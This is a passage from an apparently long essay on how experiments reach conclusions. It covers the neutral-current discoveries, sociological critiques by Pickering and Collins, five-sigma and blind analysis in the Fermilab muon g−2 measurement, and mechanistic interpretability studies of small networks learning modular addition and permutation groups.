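The corrections were quite different, but all three values of R agreed apart from statistical scatter. R also stayed the same when the physicists varied the position of the collision or the energy of the hadrons. Galison calls this *stability*, the persistence of a result when experimenters change the conditions, apparatus or analysis. Comparing the three values was especially useful because an error in the punchthrough would have shifted the first most and left the third unchanged.

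The combined value of 0.20 ± 0.05 was for a beam containing both neutrinos and antineutrinos. Aubert and colleagues estimated that neutrinos caused about 63 per cent of its charged-current events. Weighting Gargamelle's two ratios in that proportion gives 0.63 × 0.21 + 0.37 × 0.45, or about 0.30, which is higher than E1A's value but within the uncertainties of the two experiments. E1A's third paper, *Measurement of Rates for Muonless Deep Inelastic Neutrino and anti-neutrino Interactions* (1974), gave separate values of 0.11 ± 0.05 for neutrinos and 0.32 ± 0.09 for antineutrinos. Perkins notes that this pair did not fit the Weinberg–Salam theory for any value of its free parameter, so the group had evidently not just adjusted its corrections until they matched the theory.

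Sulak (2023), in *The discoveries of weak neutral currents in the US*, tells the story differently. He says that the signal never went away, that the group's leaders held back the August paper with no justification from physics, and that Cline reversed himself in December because of a telephone call from Rubbia. Sulak did much of the original analysis, which found a real effect, and he has reason to feel that the delay was unfair. But the memoranda that Galison collected contain several calculations from the rebuilt detector, including Ford and Mann's, that wrongly gave values near zero, so the delay was not only the leaders' decision. Cline called Galison's account accurate.

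### What persuaded different people

Members of the Gargamelle group looked at the same film but came to believe in neutral currents for different reasons. The single electron was enough to convince Perkins. Others found the positions of the hadron events decisive, and many thought Rousset's short calculation especially compelling because it was simple and easy to adapt. Lagarrigue trusted a rough estimate of his own. Some were not convinced until the group had dealt with cascades and kaons.

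At E1A, Sulak and Rubbia were satisfied when there were more muonless events than the simulation could explain. Cline had spent years with bubble chambers searching for what he called "gold-plated" events, single examples with no other explanation, and he thought simulations were too easy to get wrong. In October he had examined one promising event in the middle of the detector, worked out that background should produce about one like it, and discarded it. Galison thinks the five clean events in the December memorandum convinced Cline more than the simulation or the distribution did. Mann also wanted to look at the events himself, and in January he reported that 8 of 13 candidates from one set of runs were "good to look at".

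Galison traces these preferences to two traditions in particle physics. Physicists who had worked with cloud chambers and bubble chambers tended to trust a single clear picture, while those used to electronic counters trusted large numbers of events. Street and Anderson had differed in much the same way over the muon. In the 1930s the two groups worked in rival laboratories, but by 1973 each collaboration included both, and a result had to satisfy both.

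Either kind of evidence can mislead. A single picture is only as reliable as the estimate of how often background would produce it, and Perkins was lucky that his came so early. Large numbers reduce random error, but E1A had hundreds of events in November and still got the wrong answer because the same faulty correction affected them all. The simulations, the distributions and the clean events had different weaknesses, so by the end of December it was hard to think of one mistake that could explain all three.

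Galison concludes that no single moment in either experiment counts as the discovery. Gargamelle's physicists had photographs of neutral-current events in 1971 but attributed them to neutrons. Chen Ning Yang declared at the end of the Bonn conference in August 1973 that neutral currents had been discovered, and less than three months later E1A's leaders signed a letter saying that they could not find them. The sociologist Andrew Pickering saw mainly a change in how physicists chose to interpret such events. Galison describes a gradual process in which each study of the background convinced a few more people. By June 1974 groups at Argonne and Brookhaven and a second team at Fermilab had also found muonless events, using different detectors and beams.

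## Whether evidence or expectation ended the experiments

Physicists eventually agreed about the gyromagnetic ratio, the muon and neutral currents, and Galison thinks they had good reasons each time. Some sociologists of science argue instead that evidence always leaves several conclusions open, and that physicists settle on one that suits their theories, equipment or careers. If the sociologists are right, a stopping criterion is of little use, because people will stop at the convenient answer whatever the criterion requires.

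### What physicists are reluctant to give up

Galison accepts that expectations limit what an experimenter will conclude, and he sorts commitments to theories by how long they last. In the search for neutral currents, the long-term commitment was to the idea that the weak force and electromagnetism are one force. The medium-term commitment was to gauge theories, a family of theories that derive forces from symmetries, and the short-term one was to Weinberg and Salam's theory. A physicist could abandon Weinberg and Salam's theory without giving up on gauge theories, or abandon gauge theories and still hope to unify the two forces.

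Physicists also commit themselves to equipment. They often work with one type of instrument for a whole career, with one device for some years, and on a particular run of it for a shorter time. These commitments can rule out a conclusion before anyone collects data. For example, the E1A experiment could not have found neutral currents with its original electronics, whatever its members believed.

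Galison uses these different time scales to argue against the claim that theory dictates results. If it did, a new theory should bring new instruments and new data. But physicists began measuring the gyromagnetic ratio under classical electromagnetism and continued with related methods after quantum mechanics arrived, and they kept the value near 2 after discarding several explanations of it.

On Galison's account, physicists' commitments determine which alternatives they take seriously, and experiments then eliminate some of those alternatives. Within these limits, he thinks a result can grow stronger by becoming more direct or more stable. Gargamelle's physicists made their case more direct by firing protons into the chamber to test their assumptions about cascades. E1A's result proved stable when three ways of identifying muons gave the same answer.

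### Pickering's explanation of neutral currents

In the early 1980s, Andrew Pickering offered a different explanation for the discovery of neutral currents. In the 1960s, physicists attributed bursts of hadrons without a muon to neutrons. In the 1970s, they changed their cuts and calculations and counted some of these bursts as neutral currents. Pickering thought physicists adopted the new practice because it gave them more to do. Franklin (1998), in *Experiment in Physics*, quotes his remark that they "could see how to ply their trade more profitably" if neutral currents were real. The timing partly supports Pickering, because few experimenters cared about neutral currents until 't Hooft's 1971 proof made the theories that required them attractive.

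Galison's reply to such arguments is that evidence can persuade people without logically compelling them. He also argues that theories are harder to adjust than sociologists suppose, because mathematics and other known results restrict the changes a theorist can make. He adds that experimenters' own techniques restrict what they can conclude. Cline changed his mind at E1A, for example, when the group's own calculations overturned a conclusion that his earlier work had led him to expect.

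Franklin points out that Pickering appeals both to physicists' existing commitments and to their future opportunities, which can conflict. Overthrowing an accepted theory may create more work for physicists than confirming it. Pickering's explanation is therefore weak because it could fit either outcome, citing commitments if the theory survives and opportunities if it falls.

Part of Pickering's case survives the replies. They show that physicists in 1973 could not have concluded whatever they liked, but not that every reasonable person had to accept neutral currents by a particular date. Interest in the new theories also clearly affected when physicists looked for them and how hard they worked on a background that earlier groups had been content to dismiss.

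Pickering (1988) also reviewed *How Experiments End*. He admired its detail but found a tension in it. Galison writes as a historian when he shows that particular arguments persuade particular people in particular circumstances, but as a physicist when he describes the last persuasive argument in each controversy as if nobody could dispute it and treats the earlier ones with irony. As an example, Pickering cites Galison's remark that Millikan and a colleague, using the wrong particle and an incomplete formula, matched theory to data three times to within 1%.

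The complaint about Galison's style is fair, but a historian can rank the arguments without knowing who turned out to be right. E1A's November calculation relied on an estimate of punchthrough, which the group later measured, and Gargamelle's July paper relied on an assumption about cascades, which the group later tested. Physicists could see at the time that each group's later argument was based on a test of something the group had earlier taken for granted.

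One could also argue for Pickering that physicists from different traditions had no common standard of evidence. In *Image and Logic* (1997), Galison described physicists who trusted single pictures and those who trusted large numbers of events as distinct communities with their own forms of argument. The philosopher Kent Staley replied in 1999 that both communities rely on statistical arguments, even when they base a discovery on one picture. Gargamelle's photograph of a lone electron supports Staley. It convinced Perkins at first sight, but the published case depended on an estimate of how often background would produce a similar picture.

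### Collins's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more general difficulty, which he called the experimenters' regress. Physicists check that a detector works by seeing whether it gives the correct result. If they are looking for something nobody has detected before, they can learn the correct result only from a detector that works. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), considers this the biggest threat to any account of how experiments justify belief. Collins thought physicists escape the circle by negotiation, influenced partly by their careers and social interests.

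Collins's main example is the early search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that accelerating masses produce. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that two widely separated metal bars had vibrated at the same moments. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that these were not true repetitions of Weber's experiment, and that physicists had no neutral way to decide whose detector was good.

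Franklin answers that the critics could test their detectors without any gravitational waves. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars and found that their own method of analysis could detect the pulses, while Weber's could not. They also ran Weber's method on their data in case their own had missed something, and still found no gravitational waves. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between data that two detectors had recorded four hours apart, which showed that his method would find coincidences in noise. LIGO first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and they were far too weak for Weber's bars to detect.

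Collins can still object that a test pulse only stands in for a real wave. If real waves produced longer vibrations, a detector might pass the test but still miss them. The critics searched for longer pulses for this reason, but they couldn't try every possible shape. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics experiments.

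Pickering and Franklin disagreed in a similar way about the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo, who was looking for free quarks. Morpurgo measured the electric charge on small objects, expecting either whole multiples of the electron's charge or multiples of a third. At first he found a continuous range of values. He moved the plates of his apparatus farther apart, got whole numbers, and decided the apparatus was now working. Pickering argued that Morpurgo had adjusted his equipment until the results agreed with a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin replied that experiments had shown whole-number charges ever since Millikan's, so Morpurgo's apparatus had at first failed to reproduce a known result.

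Both are right about what happened. Morpurgo's expectation did decide when he stopped adjusting, but it was based on decades of measurements. His check would also have misled him if charge really had varied continuously, because he would have kept adjusting an apparatus that was already measuring it correctly.

Boyd replies to Collins that a useful calibration relies on a different signal from the one in dispute, and on procedures that physicists have already established. Those procedures depend on earlier ones, and the chain ends in assumptions that physicists hold tentatively. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, warns that physicists can't always fully separate calibration from measurement. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, they calibrate their detectors while the experiment is running, and the calibration and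 the measurements are closely interrelated. Perovic still thinks the regress does not follow. Collins is right that every calibration takes something for granted, but it doesn't have to assume the disputed result.

### Why directness and stability should persuade anyone

In his review of Galison, Franklin agreed that directness and stability are good reasons to believe a result, but complained that the book hardly explained why. The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers an answer in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). On her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. A claim passes such a test when the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

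Einstein and de Haas's value of 1.02 closely fits the theory of orbiting electrons, but their experiment was not a severe test of it. The true value was near 2, but their procedure relied on unmeasured quantities and ended when the answer looked right, so it could easily give a value near 1.

Gargamelle's proton test was severe because, if cascades had been long enough for neutrons to explain all the candidates, the protons would almost certainly have shown it. Measuring a background directly matters because the experimenter can discover that the estimate was wrong.

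Stability needs a slightly different defence. Hacking's example is a pattern of dots in cells that biologists see with several kinds of microscope. The microscopes work on different physical principles, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

This argument depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of two methods has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false signal. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both produce one is 1 per cent. If half of each method's risk comes from an assumption they share, the chance is a little over 5 per cent. Adding more methods that make the same assumption will not bring it below 5 per cent. Gargamelle's separate studies of neutrons, which shared data and assumptions, had this weakness.

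Staley's *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2004) distinguishes two benefits of a second result. It can serve as a backup if an assumption behind the first result fails, and it can be evidence that the assumption is true. E1A's thick-iron measurement had both benefits. Punchthrough did not affect it, so it would have stood even if the group had misjudged punchthrough in the thin-plate measurements. Its agreement with those measurements was also a sign that the group had judged punchthrough correctly.

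Neither philosopher solves the problem that the list of possible errors is endless. To judge whether a test is severe, an experimenter has to know how it would behave if the claim were false, and a claim can be false in ways that nobody has thought of. A severe test excludes only particular errors, so a sceptic can always ask about another. But if the sceptic has to name the error, objecting is much harder than pointing out that the list is endless.

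### The five-sigma convention

Particle physicists have one explicit stopping criterion. They generally claim a discovery only if the signal is at least five standard deviations, or "five sigma", above what background alone would produce. According to Franklin, physicists looking for new particles in the 1960s informally accepted three standard deviations, which chance produces 0.27 per cent of the time at any one point on a graph. They moved to four after someone pointed out how many graphs they were plotting.

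Suppose physicists plot 1,000 graphs in a year, each with 50 points where a bump might appear. Counting dips as well as bumps, chance should produce about 135 deviations of at least three sigma among the 50,000 points, about 3 of at least four sigma, and 0.03 of at least five.

Physicists still require five sigma before they count a result as a discovery. Space Daily's *At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists examined a dataset* (2026) describes a rare particle decay whose measurements have disagreed with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, for a decade. The latest analysis represents about 650 billion decays of B mesons, but the disagreement remains below five sigma.

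Five sigma protects only against chance. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. The cause turned out to be a disconnected cable.

### Searching until the answer looks right

Physicists find systematic errors by looking for them, so the result depends on when they stop looking. Franklin suggests that a natural time to stop is when a result agrees with earlier measurements or with theory. If the first groups were wrong, later groups that stop at agreement will tend to repeat the mistake. Franklin's example is a set of kaon measurements of CP violation, a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Their average moved by eight standard deviations around 1973. The shift doesn't prove that earlier groups had stopped at agreement, since groups with similar equipment could have independently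 overlooked the same error.

Stopping when a result agrees with expectation can give a wrong answer even when every correction is right. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, but physicists believe it is 90. A new apparatus has two hidden faults, one that lowers the reading by 10 and one that raises it by 8, so it gives 98. The experimenters look for the reason it doesn't give 90. If they first find the fault that raises the reading, they correct it, get 90 and stop. If they first find the other fault, they correct it, get 108, keep looking, and reach 100.

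In *blind analysis*, experimenters hide the answer from themselves until they have finished looking for errors, because they can't get rid of their expectations. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which collected data from 2018 to 2023, is a particularly thorough example.

### What the muon experiment measured

The British physicist Paul Dirac's theory gives a spinning particle such as the electron or the muon a g-factor of exactly 2. The true value is about 0.1 per cent higher, because short-lived "virtual" particles around the muon alter its magnetism. Physicists express the excess as the *anomaly*:

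a = (g − 2)/2

Every kind of particle can contribute to the anomaly, including undiscovered ones, so a difference between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of a new particle. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value that ended up about 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, and many physicists had reason to hope that Fermilab would confirm it.

A muon moves in a circle in a magnetic field, and the direction of its spin turns as well. Roberts (2019), in *The history of the muon (g − 2) experiments*, gives formulas for both rates. Ignoring signs, they are

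ω_c = eB/(γm)

ω_s = geB/(2m) + (1 − γ)eB/(γm)

Here ω_c is the rate at which the muon goes round and ω_s the rate at which its spin turns. B is the field, e and m are the muon's charge and mass, and γ is the factor by which relativity lengthens its life. The second term of ω_s equals eB/(γm) − eB/m. Subtracting ω_c cancels everything that contains γ:

ω_a = ω_s − ω_c = (g/2 − 1)eB/m = aeB/m

If g were exactly 2, the spin and the direction of travel would turn together. In the Fermilab ring, the spin gains about 229,000 turns a second on the direction of travel. When a muon decays, it produces a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to come out along the spin, so the number of these reaching the detectors rises and falls at the rate ω_a. The team measured the field separately, from the rate at which protons turn in it, and calculated a from the two rates.

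### Hiding the clock

A clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz controlled the equipment that timed the positrons. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set it slightly slow and kept the exact setting secret. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz. A slow clock makes every frequency measured with it look too high. At 39.998 MHz the error is 50 parts per million, which adds about 11 turns a second to a frequency of 229,000 turns a second.

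The range is also 50 parts per million wide, while the disagreement between experiment and theory was only about 2 parts per million. Nobody analysing the data could tell whether a correction was moving the answer towards the prediction or away from it. A physicist who assumed that the new data matched the earlier results could have worked out roughly how the clock was set, but would not have learned whether the data did match.

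Five teams analysed the positron data, and each added its own secret offset in software so that it could not steer towards another team's answer. Shortly before the end, they switched to a common secret offset and compared results. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, report that this exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses used for the final average. Fixing them changed those two results by a few parts per billion (ppb). The teams searched for these errors because their results disagreed with one another, and none of them could tell how the results compared with the prediction. They revealed the clock setting only after they had frozen the whole calculation.

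Blinding an analysis does not reveal its mistakes. While preparing the final result, the collaboration found three problems in its earlier blind analyses. One was a wrong sign in a correction, another was a sensitivity to small, slow changes in the detectors' response, and the third came from stray fields left by the magnets that steer muons into the ring. Together they shifted the two earlier results by 50 and 98 ppb, and the second shift was nearly half that result's total uncertainty. The team settled these corrections before it unblinded the new data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new values agree.

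The collaboration also relied on directness and stability. A device for mapping the magnetic field parks on rails inside the ring, and its parking mechanism slightly disturbs the field. Simulations of the disturbance had not matched the readings of nearby probes, so the team measured it directly and cut the resulting uncertainty from 22 ppb to 2 ppb. Partway through the experiment, the team installed a system that reduced one of the beam's main oscillations about fivefold, and ω_a did not change beyond statistical scatter.

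The team added 25 ppb to its uncertainty because a comparison with helium magnetometers showed a difference of 1.7 standard deviations and early comparisons with probes built for a Japanese experiment were inconsistent. It also investigated one batch of data that differed from the rest, found no cause and kept it, although including it moved the average of the last three years' data by 24 ppb.

In June 2025 the collaboration announced a final value of 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 ppb, better than its goal of 140 ppb. It had collected about 21 times as many muons as Brookhaven, and its result agreed with Brookhaven's. Aguillard and colleagues see no immediate way to improve much further with this technique, because no single source dominates the remaining error. This is a good reason to end a measurement, whether or not the value agrees with theory.

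### The prediction that moved

The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, publishes the standard prediction. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) replaced the group's 2020 value just before Fermilab's announcement. The table compares both predictions with the average of the Fermilab and Brookhaven measurements, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

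| | Anomaly | Measurement minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | |
| 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 261.5 ± 45 (5.8 standard deviations) |
| 2025 prediction | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5 ± 64 (0.6 standard deviations) |

The final measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by well over five sigma, the threshold for a discovery, but agrees with the 2025 prediction. This is partly because the newer prediction is less certain, but mainly because the predicted value changed.

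Nearly all of the change comes from one small term, the effect of virtual hadrons. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the 2020 estimate of its main part as 6,931 ± 40 in the same units and the 2025 estimate as 7,132 ± 61, a rise of about 3 per cent in a term that makes up about 0.006 per cent of the anomaly. In 2020 theorists derived the term from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons. In 2025 they used lattice calculations, in which supercomputers apply the theory of the strong force to a grid of points in space and time.

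The theorists changed methods because the collision experiments disagreed with one another. A recent measurement by the CMD-3 group in Russia conflicts with the older ones, and the Theory Initiative decided not to average them. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues say in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) that their lattice calculation completely eliminates the old discrepancy between theory and experiment.

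Agreement with experiment does not seem to be why these theorists stopped. The first lattice calculation with an uncertainty below 1 per cent appeared in 2021, when the standard prediction was still the lower one, and several other groups have since done the full calculation. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller part of the hadron term. Their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates based on the collision data without CMD-3, and this disagreement still has to be explained.

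*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) suggests that correcting the collision data for mixing between the photon and a short-lived particle called the rho meson would largely remove the conflict with the lattice results. If so, the older measurements may have agreed with one another partly because physicists had misinterpreted them all in the same way. Aguillard and colleagues consider the comparison with theory unsettled until someone resolves the conflict.

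Two planned experiments would provide evidence with different weaknesses from the existing evidence. *Status of the Muon g-2/EDM Experiment at J-PARC* (2025) describes a Japanese project to measure the anomaly again with a much colder muon beam and a compact ring. Its first phase should reach a precision of about 400 ppb, which is worse than Fermilab's, but it will not share all of Fermilab's possible errors. At CERN, the MUonE experiment would determine the hadron term by scattering muons off electrons, without using the disputed collision data or a lattice calculation.

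## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers who train a very small network on simple arithmetic can, unlike the physicists, check every possible input, and they have done so to test claims about how such networks work.

On a clock, 10 plus 5 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Addition *modulo* a number works the same way. You add, divide by that number and keep the remainder. Modulo 113, 50 plus 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

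Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It had four attention heads, followed by 512 units that turn negative values into zero. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

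After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training pairs but still got the others wrong. At around 10,000 passes, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. A memorised table has no entries for unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a method for computing the answers.

### Turning numbers into angles

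Nanda and colleagues claimed that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and the network combines two such points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

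cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. But with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies. The table shows how this works for 50 + 80, assuming all five count equally.

| Frequency k | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 16 | Score for 9 | Score for 1 |
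|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the answer 9 scores almost as high as 17, but frequency 35 sharply lowers its total. The waves all peak together only at the right answer, and no wrong answer totals more than 2.59.

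### What each test ruled out

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the weights. The network uses a table to convert each number into activations. They split this table into its 56 possible frequencies and found that only six had any noticeable strength, five of which the later parts of the network used. Such a regular pattern was very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could still have been a by-product of training that played no part in the answer.

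They therefore traced how the network calculates its scores. The weights that connect the 512 units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Each pattern picks out a combination of units that closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of its variance. So the scores depended on the waves in the form that the claim required.

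Finally, they used ablation. The table shows the network's *loss*, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing at random would result in a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
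| Keep only the ten combinations of units | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten combinations of units | 5.27 |

General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the jump to 5.27, because removing the other 95 per cent of the frequencies slightly lowered the loss. This also counts against a hidden second method that helps compute the answer, since removing it should have raised the loss.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results. Each had three or four important frequencies, though not the same ones. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

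Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They concluded that every network that trained with a standard penalty on large weights and learned to add used some version of the method. The cosine formula fitted one of these networks, which trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, much less well than the rest. It explained only 64 per cent of the variance in that network's scores, compared with 95 per cent for the main network. The poorly fitted network would have been a good place to look for a different method.

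### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in networks that added modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. A Clock has to multiply waves in *a* by waves in *b*. Attention heads can help with this, because they multiply what they take from one position by a fraction that can depend on another. When Zhong and colleagues fixed these fractions so that the heads always drew equally on both numbers, the network still learned to add.

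It did so by finding the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint gives half the angle of a + b, and the later units double it. The score for c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer fall within a pair of opposite slices of the circle. It works poorly for pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. In the real network, one circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs, and three circles together for 91 per cent.

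The extra factor depends on a − b, which helps tell the methods apart. The scores depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but mostly did not in one with normal attention. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained 75 per cent, which might have seemed fairly good to someone who had no other formula to compare it with.

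A Pizza network would probably also pass most of the earlier tests, because it has the same waves in its weights and fails without them. The ablations had shown which waves mattered but not what the network did with them, much as the experiments of 1937 showed that the muon existed but not what kind of particle it was.

Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and normal attention and found a sharp switch from one method to the other. But only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the researchers explained little about the rest.

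Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out another gap. Both earlier groups had shown what the 512 units produced without explaining how. For Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that the units approximate an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs through a full turn. Each unit has its own value of φ and acts as one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The weights support this, because the values of φ are spread roughly evenly round the circle and the angle in each unit's outgoing weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its incoming ones.

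### Are they the same method?

Two studies from 2025, which share most of their authors, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets.

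This would explain why the networks need so few frequencies. For a modulus of 113, McCracken and colleagues' formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues also found that in networks of one to four layers, the input to each first-layer unit is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. A network using the Clock algorithm should already have multiplied the two waves by that point. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas containing products to the units' outputs, but a unit can create such products itself when it sets negative values to zero. The formulas' good fit is therefore compatible with either account.

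Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They plotted the inputs to all the units that shared a frequency. In both networks the points formed the same disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave almost the same picture. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

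There is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in nearly the same way. It is less clear that they use the same method throughout, because the scores in Zhong and colleagues' two networks still depended on a − b to very different degrees. The new networks also added modulo 59 and were trained on 90 per cent of the pairs, so the result may not apply to the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

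Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same method. McCracken and colleagues compare Clocks and Pizzas to two programs that perform the same search but store their data differently. They may well be right at that level of description, but that description is looser, so it rules out fewer alternatives.

### Rearranging five objects

A *group* is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is a simple example. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a more complicated group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

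Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of modular addition to groups like this. They proposed that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a rotation or reflection, and then multiplies the matrices. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices rotate a circle.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every unit took only a few values, one for each *coset* of a smaller group inside the larger one. A coset is a set of related elements, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. They argue that the network uses cosets to narrow down the answer.

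In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both groups had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. They found that in the most common case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the points in the same way. Units built from these points have both properties the earlier groups had noticed. They also explained that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another because the common kind needs at least 25 units and the rare kind at least 100.

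Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by intervening on their networks in several ways. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account could not fit and got results in the same direction, so the interventions were not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

### Using an explanation to prove something

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it gets at least a certain share of inputs right without running all of them. Wu and colleagues' version has four steps:

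1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation says.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible error.

If the right answer leads by 3 points and the errors can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must be correct on that input. If the errors could reduce it by 4, the input counts as a failure, even though the network may well get it right. A false explanation therefore makes the possible errors larger and the guarantee weaker, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

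Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. The table gives the average accuracy that different proofs guaranteed.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
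| Split the network into three paths and check each | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound with no understanding of how it works, so a tight bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also much shorter than this exhaustive check. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that among proofs of similar length, more accurate explanations tended to give tighter bounds.

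Wu and colleagues then applied the test to the rival accounts of rearrangements, using 100 networks. The coset account could not guarantee any accuracy for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but could not guarantee any accuracy for roughly half of the networks. When they examined these failures, they found that 45 networks did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the expected units were missing. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 92 per cent.

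These failures make a strong case for the method, because all 100 networks had the features that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues had described. A check for those features would have passed every network.

### What a bound leaves open

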